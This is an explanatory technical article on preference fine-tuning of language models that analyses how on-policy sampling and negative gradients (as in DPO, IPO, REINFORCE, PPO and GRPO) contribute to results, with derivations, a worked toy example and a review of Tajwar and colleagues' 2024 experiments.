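# On-policy sampling and negative gradients in preference fine-tuning: the experiments that try to separate them

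## On-policy samples, negative gradients and the four ways to combine them

Preference fine-tuning is a training stage in which developers adjust a large language model using judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. It follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. Comparisons suit qualities such as tone or helpfulness, which people can recognise more easily than they can define. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT.

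Preference fine-tuning methods that work well tend to train on responses the model has only just produced and to explicitly lower the probability of the worse responses. These two features often occur together, which makes their separate contributions hard to distinguish. Since 2024, several groups have run experiments that vary one while holding the other fixed.

### From example answers to preferences

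*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic pipeline as three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. The resulting model is called the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Preference training starts from this policy, and researchers measure how far the model drifts from it. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for picking actions. Here it is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$.

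A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label that marks one as the winner $y_w$ and the other as the loser $y_l$. The labels come from people or, very often now, from another model. A reward model turns such pairs into a score $r(x,y)$ for any response, including responses that no annotator has seen. The usual recipe assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

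The probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference in their scores. If the scores are equal, each response wins half the time, and if they differ by 2, the higher-scoring response wins about 88% of the time. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$.

The last step looks for a policy with high reward that stays near the reference:

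$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that optimises it too hard produces responses that score well but are not good. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

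Experimenters need to tell whether fine-tuning has improved the model. Many replace human judgement with a scorer they can query at will, often a larger model, and treat its score, called the gold reward, as the truth.

### Why the question arose

In 2023 and 2024, developers had three different ways to use the same preference pairs. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm of the early RLHF systems, samples new responses from the policy, scores them with a reward model trained on the pairs, and makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses neither sampling nor a separate reward model. It trains on a fixed set of pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one. The simplest method is supervised training on only the preferred responses.

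*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reviews several comparisons of these methods, which did not agree. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated annotators, PPO and DPO performed best, while some supervised variants did no better than plain supervised fine-tuning. Another group found that PPO outperformed DPO on many practical tasks. A third found that contrastive and supervised training performed about equally well when the responses came from the same AI model that supplied the preferences.

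These results don't show which feature matters. PPO has fresh samples and a negative gradient, DPO has only the negative gradient, and training on winners has neither. If PPO beats training on winners, either feature could be responsible. Comparing PPO with DPO comes closer to isolating the effect of fresh samples, since both push losers down, but PPO also uses an explicit reward model, limits the size of each update, and has a second network that predicts reward token by token. Any of these could be a confound, something that changes along with the factor under test and might explain the result.

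It was not obvious that fresh samples would help. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that acts in the world gets back real outcomes. In RLHF, as Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, the reward model that scores the fresh responses has learned from the same pairs that DPO uses directly, so no new human judgement is added. The question also mattered in practice, because training on stored pairs is much simpler and cheaper. As of late 2026, Lambert puts DPO and its relatives "a hair behind" reinforcement learning and says they are still widely used because they are easy to run.

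### Six losses in one form

The losses in these experiments look unalike on paper. For a single pair, though, nearly all of them produce an update of one shape, which Tajwar and colleagues use in their theoretical analysis:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big[\,c_1 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \;-\; c_2 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\,\big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. The coefficient $c_1$ sets how strongly the update pushes the winner's log-probability up, and $c_2$ sets how strongly it pushes the loser's down. A loss has a negative gradient when $c_2>0$ and is positive-only when $c_2=0$. This definition covers only the term in the update, not the resulting change in probabilities.

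Supervised training on the winner, or Pref-FT, minimises

$$L = -\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),$$

which is plain imitation of the better answer. Best-of-2 has the same loss, but the experimenter draws two samples, scores them and keeps the better one. With more samples it becomes Best-of-$N$.

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) imitates every response, with exponentially more weight on the better ones:

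$$L = -\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The temperature $\beta$ sets how steeply a response's weight rises with its reward. Tajwar and colleagues usually set it to 0.1 in their small simulated problems, where a response whose normalised reward is 0.1 higher gets about 2.7 times the weight.

DPO takes a short derivation. The KL-penalised objective above has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels when this goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains depends only on the policy and the reference:

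$$L = -\log\sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The quantity $h$ measures how much more the policy favours the winner over the loser than the reference policy does, and DPO keeps increasing it.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) widens the same gap, but only as far as a fixed target:

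$$L = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

A larger $\tau$ means a smaller target and so less drift. Tang and colleagues write the target as $\beta/2$, so a larger $\beta$ allows more drift, although they describe it as stronger regularisation. DPO and IPO are the standard contrastive losses, which push the winner's probability up and the loser's down together.

REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient algorithm, draws $y$ from the current policy and compares its reward with a baseline $b$, for instance the average reward in the batch:

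$$L = -\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Training raises the probability of responses whose reward is above the baseline and lowers the probability of the rest. The baseline reduces noise, and Lambert shows that it doesn't change the expected update on fresh samples.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the developer DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, grades on a curve. It draws $G$ responses to each prompt and measures each against its siblings:

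$$L = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The clipping, which comes from PPO, switches off the update for a response once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction.

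Differentiating each loss gives the coefficients, up to constant factors and leaving aside GRPO's separate KL term:

| Loss | $c_1$ (winner up) | $c_2$ (loser down) |
|---|---|---|
| Pref-FT, Best-of-2 | $1$ | $0$ |
| RWR | $\exp(r_w/\beta)$ | $0$ (see below) |
| DPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ |
| IPO | $1/\tau - 2h$ | $1/\tau - 2h$ |
| REINFORCE | $r_w - b$ | $b - r_l$ |
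| GRPO, two samples, first step | $1$ | $1$ |

RWR does not fit the form neatly because it also gives the loser a small positive weight, $\exp(r_l/\beta)$, which makes its $c_2$ negative. It belongs with the positive-only losses because no term in it pushes any response down.

DPO's coefficient starts at $\beta/2$, because $h$ is zero while the policy equals the reference, and shrinks as $h$ grows. IPO's starts at $1/\tau$, reaches zero when $h$ reaches its target, and then changes sign, so if $h$ overshoots, the update narrows the gap between winner and loser. (The appendix of Tajwar and colleagues gives the IPO coefficient with the opposite sign because it appears there in the gradient of the loss rather than in the update.) In REINFORCE, the sign depends on the baseline. If an easy prompt yields two responses that both beat the batch average, the update raises the probability of both.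 GRPO with two samples ignores the size of the reward gap, so a small gap has the same effect as a large one.

The table also shows that comparing DPO with Pref-FT, the most natural test of the negative gradient, does not isolate its effect. Pref-FT sets $c_2$ to zero, but it also replaces DPO's fading weight on the winner with a constant one and drops the reference policy from the loss. A strict test would keep DPO's $c_1$ and delete only the second term.

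### The two-by-two table

A loss fixes the coefficients. It does not, by itself, fix where the responses come from. DPO can run on pairs that the current policy has just produced and a reward model has just ranked, and Best-of-$N$ can run on a file of old samples. That freedom is what makes a controlled experiment possible, with four cells, each a combination of sample source and loss type:

| | Positive-only loss ($c_2 = 0$) | Negative gradient ($c_2 > 0$) |
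|---|---|---|
| Stored samples | Pref-FT, offline RWR, offline Best-of-$N$ | DPO, IPO |
| Fresh samples | online RWR, online Best-of-$N$ | REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO, online DPO, online IPO |

Suppose that four models, one from each cell, play against a common opponent and win the following percentages of comparisons. The numbers are invented.

| | $c_2 = 0$ | $c_2 > 0$ | Gain from negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
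| Stored | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Fresh | 58 | 60 | 2 |
| Gain from fresh samples | 8 | 0 | |

The main effect of a factor is its average gain over both settings of the other factor. For the negative gradient that is $(10+2)/2 = 6$ points, and for fresh samples $(8+0)/2 = 4$. Both averages mislead here because the gain from each factor depends on the other. The negative gradient adds 10 points on stored samples but only 2 on fresh ones. This dependence is called the interaction, and its size is the difference between the two gains, $2 - 10 = -8$ points.

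If the two features didn't interact, their gains would add, and the cell with both fresh samples and a negative gradient would score 68. A score of 75 would mean that each feature makes the other more valuable, while a score of 60 would mean that either feature can substitute for the other.

A study that compared only PPO with training on winners would produce scores of 50 and 60, but it would produce the same scores if the whole gain came from fresh samples and none from the negative gradient. Even with all four cells, an interaction is harder to estimate precisely than a simple gain, because it combines the noise of four scores instead of two. A ceiling on scores can also hide an interaction. If three cells already win 95% of comparisons, the fourth can score at most five points higher.

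### From fresh to stored

"On-policy" is a matter of degree, though the rows of the table suggest a clean division. The most on-policy sample is a response drawn from the policy as it stands at the moment of the update. Strict REINFORCE uses each such sample for a single step and then discards it.

Few systems are that strict. Lambert describes policy-gradient methods as on-policy in derivation and slightly off-policy in practice. Systems commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that generated the responses. PPO and GRPO use the ratio $\rho$ to correct for this. Large training systems add a further lag when the machines that generate text run on older weights than the machines that train, and responses from these earlier versions of the policy are called stale.

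Tajwar and colleagues vary the staleness of the samples in two ways. First, they draw a larger batch and work through it once in minibatches of fixed size. With minibatches of 64 responses, a batch of 64 allows one update before resampling, while a batch of 256 allows four, and the last of these uses responses sampled three updates earlier. Second, they pass over the same batch several times, which makes the samples stale and also reuses them.

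Further along the scale, the experimenter samples only once, from the starting model. Those responses come from the current policy at the first update but become more out of date with each later one. At the far end, none of the responses come from the policy. For example, the recent open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were trained on pairs in which Qwen 3 32B wrote the winning response and the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the losing one. Any response in a dataset that was complete before training began is an offline, or stored, sample, whoever wrote it.

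Researchers draw the line between on-policy and off-policy at different points on this scale. Tang and colleagues compare the two ends, using responses from the current policy in one arm and from a fixed dataset in the other. Practitioners who build preference datasets sometimes use "on-policy" for a stored collection in which only some of the responses came from the model in training; Lambert gives Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from 2024, as an example. In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) count only samples from the current policy as on-policy and class replayed responses from its earlier versions as off-policy. Tajwar and colleagues class every method that keeps drawing new responses during training as on-policy, even when it reuses them. A response on its third pass through PPO is therefore off-policy by the survey's definition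 but on-policy by Tajwar and colleagues' definition.

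## Why a negative gradient does different work on fresh and on stored samples

The effect of a negative gradient depends on where the samples come from, even though the two-by-two table treats sample source and loss type as separate choices. On responses drawn from the current policy, raising the probability of winners and lowering the probability of losers move the model in the same direction on average, so a negative gradient mainly changes the size and noise of the steps. On stored responses, the two updates point in different directions, and the one that lowers the probability of losers may continue indefinitely.

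### Why fresh samples make the two pushes equivalent

Write $g(y)$ for the gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Probabilities sum to one, so over samples from the current policy this gradient averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[g(y)] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

A loss that raised every fresh sample with the same weight would, on average, change nothing.

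This is why a baseline leaves REINFORCE's expected update alone:

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-b)\,g(y)] = \mathbb{E}[r\,g(y)] - b\,\mathbb{E}[g(y)] = \mathbb{E}[r\,g(y)].$$

The choice of baseline $b$ does not change the expected REINFORCE update, as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, REINFORCE never pushes a response down with $b=0$, but with $b=0.5$ it pushes down every response that scores below one half. Whether a gradient is called "negative" therefore depends partly on the choice of $b$.

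The result for pairs is a derivation made here from this standard baseline result. Draw $y_1$ and $y_2$ independently from the current policy and let any judge, however unreliable, pick the winner. Labelling only decides which response is which, so $g(y_w)+g(y_l)=g(y_1)+g(y_2)$, and the right-hand side averages to zero. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[g(y_w)] = -\,\mathbb{E}[g(y_l)], \qquad \mathbb{E}[g(y_w)-g(y_l)] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[g(y_w)].$$

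If the winner and loser have constant weights $c_1$ and $c_2$, the expected contrastive update is $(c_1+c_2)\,\mathbb{E}[g(y_w)]$. With equal weights, this is exactly twice the positive-only update. A loss that only lowers the probability of losers has the same expected direction as one that only raises the probability of winners.

With plain gradient descent and the same learning rate for both losses, the contrastive loss produces steps twice as long, which confounds experiments that compare them. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient by its recent size, remove most of the difference in step length.

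### A policy with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the policy gives A probability 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2. The judge always prefers C to B and B to A. Each response has its own adjustable score, or logit, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) derives that raising a response's log-probability increases its logit by one minus its probability and decreases every other response's logit by that other response's probability. The expected positive-only update is therefore the distribution of winners minus the policy, and the expected contrastive update is the distribution of winners minus that of losers.

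In a fresh pair, C wins if at least one draw is C, which has probability $1-0.8^2=0.36$. A wins only if both draws are A, which has probability 0.25. When the draws are identical, one copy counts as the winner and the other as the loser. The stored pairs come from a different distribution, in which A has probability 0.2, B has 0.3 and C has 0.5.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
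| Fresh pairs: winners | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Fresh pairs: losers | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Fresh, positive-only update | −0.25 | +0.09 | +0.16 |
| Fresh, contrastive update | −0.50 | +0.18 | +0.32 |
| Stored pairs: winners | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Stored pairs: losers | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Stored, positive-only update | −0.46 | −0.09 | +0.55 |
| Stored, contrastive update | −0.32 | −0.18 | +0.50 |

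On fresh pairs, the update with the negative gradient is exactly double the positive-only update. A's logit falls even under the positive-only loss, because A makes up half of the policy's output but only a quarter of the winners.

On stored pairs, the two updates are about 12 degrees apart. Adding the push on losers doubles the downward push on B but weakens the one on A, the worst response. Pushing a response down raises the logits of all the others. The policy produces A half the time, but only 36% of the stored losers are A, so the push on B and C raises A's logit more than the push on A lowers it.

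The negative gradient is still useful on fresh samples because it reduces noise in the update. If we halve the contrastive update so that it has the same average as the positive-only update, the variance of a single pair's update, summed over the three logits, is 0.21 for the contrastive loss and 0.66 for the positive-only loss. The positive-only loss would therefore need about three times as many pairs to estimate the same direction equally well.

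### Where the equivalence stops being exact

The weights in DPO and IPO vary with the gap $h$, so for these losses the result is exact only while the policy equals the reference. Once the policy moves away from the reference, the weights depend on which responses were drawn, and the winner and loser terms no longer mirror each other. With DPO at $\beta=0.1$, for example, a pair with $h=20$ has about a quarter of its initial weight.

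Selecting pairs has a similar effect. In the example, discarding pairs of identical responses makes the contrastive update between 1.58 and 1.63 times the positive-only one, depending on the logit, so the directions differ slightly. Identical long responses are rare, but discarding pairs with nearly equal rewards is also a form of selection. If the experimenter draws four responses and keeps only the best and the worst, the expected push on the best mirrors the sum of the pushes on the other three, not the push on the worst alone.

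GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and that average includes the response itself. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) note in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that for fresh samples this only scales the expected gradient by $1-1/G$. Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a larger effect, because it gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, a bias that Lambert describes.

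With rewards of 0 and 1, the positive and negative parts of GRPO's update still have the same expected direction for any one prompt, at least on the first step after sampling and ignoring the KL term and any length normalisation. If the model solves the prompt with probability $s$, the same algebra shows that the positive part contributes a share $1-s$ of the expected update and the negative part a share $s$. Deleting the negative part therefore removes 90% of the expected update on a prompt the model solves nine times in ten, but only 10% on one it solves once in ten. Across a dataset, this gives hard prompts more relative weight and can change the direction of the overall update.

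In *SRFT*, a method that mixes imitation and reinforcement learning, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the objective for fresh samples, which uses rewards of +1 and −1, into a positive and a negative part. They describe the positive part as similar to supervised training and the negative part as reducing the probability of wrong answers. By the identity, the two parts have equal expected gradients. Replacing the variable weight on the positive part with a constant lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 59.1% to 56.2%. But that weight also sets how much the fresh samples count relative to the demonstrations in the total loss, so the result does not show that the positive part has a different effect from the negative part.

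Real training also uses finite batches, where two update rules can give different results even if their expected gradients point in the same direction. If all the rewards in a group are equal, subtracting the group average leaves no gradient. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) found this in 69% of groups of four in its main run. A fixed baseline of 0.5 still produces a gradient from those groups, although its expected update differs from the group-average update only by a constant factor. According to the paper, learning depended on how many such groups the rule could use, not on the size of the expected gradient.

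Staleness breaks the identity itself. If the samples come from another distribution $q$, the average of $g$ under $q$ is generally not zero. Marek and Ryabinin split the resulting update, token by token, into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,g] = \mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\mathbb{E}_q[g] + \mathrm{Cov}_q(R,g).$$

The covariance term captures which tokens led to reward. The other term, called drift, pulls the policy towards the sampler in proportion to the average reward, regardless of what the samples contained.

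They tested the consequences on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. On stored samples, training was stable only when rewards were +1 and 0. They then let the model generate its own samples, using a copy with slightly perturbed weights that they refreshed after every step. On these samples, rewards of +1 and 0 were the least stable choice, and group-centred rewards, which include negative values, were the most stable. Unlike a fixed sampler, the flawed copy changes as the model does, so the copy's errors can build up. Centring the rewards reduces the pull towards the copy, so a negative gradient can stabilise training on nearly fresh samples.

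### Why pushing down stored responses may never end

Positive-only training on stored data converges when the policy matches the distribution of winners. In the example, the logits stop moving with A at 0.04, B at 0.21 and C at 0.75. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) note in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that the objective has an upper bound, which makes such training stable. But the policy stays close to the data and can improve only so far before it needs new samples.

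The unit-weight contrastive loss has no stopping point here, because the policy's own probabilities cancel from the update. The update stays at (−0.32, −0.18, +0.50) however far the policy has moved. After ten steps of size one, C has a probability of 99.8%. C is the best response in this example, but the update would continue in the same way if the labels were wrong.

Fresh and stored samples differ in how often a bad response comes up. Each negative update lowers the response's logit by $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is its current probability, so the update grows slightly stronger as the response becomes less likely. But a fresh sampler draws the response only a fraction $\pi$ of the time, so the average update, $\pi(1-\pi)$, shrinks to zero as $\pi$ does. In a fixed dataset, the response's frequency stays the same. If it makes up 30% of the rejected responses and its probability has fallen to 0.001,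 the average update is still about 0.3, compared with 0.001 under fresh sampling.

Le Roux and colleagues show that on stored samples a baseline acts like a KL term, pulling the policy towards the data when the baseline is negative and pushing it away when the baseline is positive. Lowering the baseline far enough guarantees stability, but it also removes the negative examples altogether. Their method instead shrinks the update on responses that are already unlikely under the policy.

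Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, work out how much pushing down stored data can bear. They prove that, under repeated pushes, the probability of a stored response eventually decays exponentially. What happens to the policy as a whole depends on $\rho$, the total strength of the push-down divided by that of the pull-up. If $\rho$ is below 1, the policy can settle at

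$$m_+ + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,(m_+ - m_-),$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the distributions of winners and losers. This point lies beyond the winners, on the side away from the losers. With $\rho=0.1$, the example settles at about 0.004 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.81 for C. At $\rho=1/9$ the formula gives A a probability of zero, and above that a negative one, so no finite resting point exists and A's logit falls without end. At $\rho=1$, the case of unit-weight pairs, the policy drifts persistently unless winners and losers have the same distribution. Above 1, no resting point is stable.

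DPO limits the drift by giving a pair less weight as the gap between winner and loser grows, and IPO limits it by setting a fixed target for that gap. If the labels always agree, though, no finite gap minimises the DPO loss. Both losses control only the gap, so the probabilities of both responses can fall as long as the loser's falls further.

### Where the probability goes

Pushing down one response raises the total probability of the others, whether or not they are good. Suppose a stored example pushes down B and the loss has no matching pull on a winner. One step of size one changes the logits of A, B and C by +0.5, −0.7 and +0.2. B falls from 30% to 12%, C stays at 20%, and A rises from 50% to 68%. A is the worst response, but it gains all of the probability B lost because it was already the most likely. With fresh samples, A would soon be sampled, lose a comparison and become less likely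 again, but if the stored data doesn't include A, nothing corrects the mistake.

A contrastive pair avoids this spillover when every response has its own logit, because the pull on the winner cancels it. A language model has no such separate logits. Its responses share parameters, and a small step changes the winner's log-probability in proportion to

$$\|g(y_w)\|^2 - g(y_w)\cdot g(y_l).$$

If the loser's gradient is large and points in much the same direction as the winner's, the winner's probability falls along with the loser's, as Tajwar et al. and Tang et al. observed. The probability they lose moves to responses outside the pair.

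*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gave an early account of this by tracing how training on one response changes the model's predictions for others. It named the outcome the squeezing effect and used it to explain why running DPO on stored data for too long makes even the desired outputs less likely. DPO's fading weight does not always prevent this effect. In models that handle both images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes it to easy negatives, which are losers that the model already separates well from the winners. The loss on such pairs is small, but the loser's part of the gradient can remain disproportionately large.

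Moving beyond the data can also help. When Huo and colleagues gradually strengthened the negative gradient in a simulated task, reward on new cases first rose above the positive-only level and then collapsed. They had placed the best action beyond the positive-only solution, so the task shows that such a gain is possible but not how common it is. In language models, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated DPO's positive and negative parts and found that the negative part had no clear effect on where training led within the training distribution. Later in training, the negative part did shape behaviour outside that distribution, and the paper suggests this may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

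## Tajwar et al. 2024: varying the samples, the loss and then both

Tajwar and colleagues tested on-policy sampling and negative gradients in three steps. First, they kept the loss fixed and let the samples go stale. Next, they trained only on stored responses and changed the loss. Finally, they applied a contrastive loss to fresh samples and compared it with the other methods. The paper shows most results as training curves and gives final scores for only four methods on three small tasks.

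### The training loop and the tasks

Every method in the study uses the same training loop with different settings. Each round starts with a batch of $B$ responses, either from the current policy or from a stored dataset. A reward model scores them if the method needs it. The loop then splits the batch into minibatches of a fixed size $M$ and takes one gradient step on each. It passes over the whole batch $T$ times before collecting the next one. An experimenter can therefore change $B$, $T$, the loss or the source of the responses separately.

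The simplest task is a bandit problem, in which the policy acts once and receives a reward, with no later consequences. The prompt is a single token. The response is a string of ten tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100, and its reward is the average of its tokens' rewards. Token number $a$ earns one of the following, depending on the version of the task:

$$R_1(a) = \exp\!\Big(-\Big(\frac{a-70}{10}\Big)^2\Big), \qquad R_2(a) = \exp\!\Big(-\Big(\frac{a-20}{10}\Big)^2\Big).$$

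The reference policy draws its tokens from a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails, centred near token 15. It produces token 20, the best under $R_2$, about eight times as often as token 70, the best under $R_1$. If the ten tokens in a response are independent, a perfect response under $R_1$ is about a billion times rarer than one under $R_2$. The policy is a tiny transformer with 0.9 million parameters, and it trains on the true reward, so reward-model errors can't affect the results.

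Three further tasks use language models but make the reward depend only on length. In Min Length, the shorter response wins, so the ideal response is empty. In Mode Length, the response closer to the dataset's average length of 203 wins. Skew Length also rewards short responses, but Tajwar and colleagues truncated 95% of the stored responses to lengths drawn from an exponential distribution, so the stored data look little like the reference policy's output. In all three tasks, methods that sample fresh responses train against a reward model learned from preference pairs, while the researchers can compute the true reward from length.

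The last two tasks use realistic instructions. For AlpacaFarm, the reference policy is built on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. This policy generated two responses to each prompt, and AlpacaFarm's reward model was used to choose the preferred one. For UltraFeedback, the policy is the larger Mistral-7B, first trained to imitate GPT-3.5's responses. The stored responses come from other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the gold reward comes from UltraRM, a reward model built on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2.

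The stored responses therefore differ between the two realistic tasks. AlpacaFarm's came from the policy as it was when training began and became more off-policy as it changed, while UltraFeedback's never came from the policy.

### Fresher samples under a fixed loss

In the staleness experiments on the length tasks, Tajwar and colleagues fixed the minibatch at 64 responses and set $B$ to 64, 128, 192 or 256. They used each response for one gradient step.

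On Min Length, PPO with smaller batches produced shorter responses and so earned a higher true reward. The runs with $B=64$ and $B=128$ also raised the reward model's score faster than the other two. On Skew Length the order was the same, but the gaps in the reward model's score were much wider. On Mode Length, where the reference policy already produces responses of roughly the right length, $B$ made little difference. RWR and REINFORCE followed the same pattern across the three tasks, although some of the runs with the freshest samples were unstable.

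The bandit experiment gave a similar result for best-of-$N$ with ten responses per prompt. With the total number of samples fixed, smaller and more frequent batches led to faster learning and higher reward under both reward functions. Stale samples did much less harm under $R_2$, where the reference policy already favours the best tokens. Tajwar and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the policy in training and the version that generated the samples. This divergence peaked higher with larger batches, which confirms that $B$ controlled staleness.

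Tajwar et al. ran the test on AlpacaFarm with RWR and REINFORCE, and both earned less gold reward as $B$ grew. This pair of results is the most useful one for the two-by-two table, because RWR is positive-only and REINFORCE has a negative gradient. Fresher samples helped with each kind of loss, on realistic data and with a standard language model. But the paper plots the two losses separately and doesn't compare the sizes of their gains, so we can't tell whether fresh samples matter more for one than for the other.

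The experiment controlled other factors well. After the same number of updates, every run had used the same number of responses, in minibatches of the same size. The normalisation of rewards did change with $B$. Tajwar and colleagues subtract the batch's average reward and divide by its standard deviation, and a larger batch gives a steadier estimate of both. That should favour the stale runs, so it can't explain why the fresh ones did better.

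The narrow range of staleness is a more serious limit. Even the stalest of these language-model runs replaced its responses every four updates, so all of them learned from text the policy had recently written, and none from a fixed dataset of human responses. The experiment shows that very fresh samples beat slightly older ones, but later papers sometimes draw a broader conclusion from it. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), for instance, cites the study among its evidence that offline algorithms generally deliver less improvement than online ones. The few runs relevant to that claim, described below, apply the same contrastive loss to stored and fresh pairs.

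### Using each sample more than once

The effects of raising $T$ were much less regular. With RWR on the bandit, more reuse generally slowed learning, but five passes worked better than two, and ten worked better than seven. On Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight passes as with one. Best-of-$N$ improved from one pass to two, then got worse with more. On Skew Length, two or four passes beat one, but PPO became unstable at eight.

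Tajwar and colleagues attribute PPO's general tolerance of sample reuse to its clipping, which best-of-$N$ lacks. When best-of-$N$ repeatedly imitates old samples, it pulls the policy back towards the version that generated them, which reduces exploration. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because PPO and best-of-$N$ also differ in whether they lower the probability of responses, and the study has no run of PPO without clipping.

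Reuse also changes the ratio of updates to data. A policy that makes eight passes takes eight times as many updates per sampled response as a policy that makes one, so after the same number of updates it has trained on an eighth as many responses. With the same number of responses, two passes can therefore beat one even if staleness does some harm, because the extra updates may help more than the staleness hurts. The batch-size experiment avoids this problem and is the better measure of staleness.

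### Adding a push-down term to best-of-N

To test the negative gradient, Tajwar and colleagues turned off fresh sampling altogether. Their most direct test uses the bandit. The reference policy writes ten responses to each prompt, and offline best-of-$N$ imitates the highest-scoring one and ignores the other nine. The modified version also pushes those nine down:

$$L = -\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x) \;+\; \beta\sum_{y_j\neq y_{\text{best}}}\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x).$$

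$\beta$ sets the strength of the push and was usually 1. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so this loss can decrease without bound. Tajwar and colleagues therefore stop pushing a response's probability down once it falls below a threshold, whose value they don't give.

The loss term that raises the probability of the best response has the same weight as before and applies to the same response. The loss still has no reference policy.

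The push-down term clearly improved best-of-$N$ under both reward functions. Tajwar and colleagues say in one passage that the modified loss closes the gap to offline IPO, but in a later one that it still falls short of the contrastive loss. Plain best-of-$N$ and RWR did worse than IPO under both rewards, though RWR came close under $R_2$. In an even simpler bandit with one-token responses, plain best-of-$N$ beat IPO under $R_2$. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that maximum likelihood works well when there are so few possible responses.

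With a $\beta$ of 1, the loss lowers the probability of nine responses for every one it raises. The total downward push is therefore nine times the upward pull, far above the ratio of 1 beyond which Huo and colleagues found no stable resting point. This explains why the loss needed a threshold, and it means the experiment tested a very strong negative gradient.

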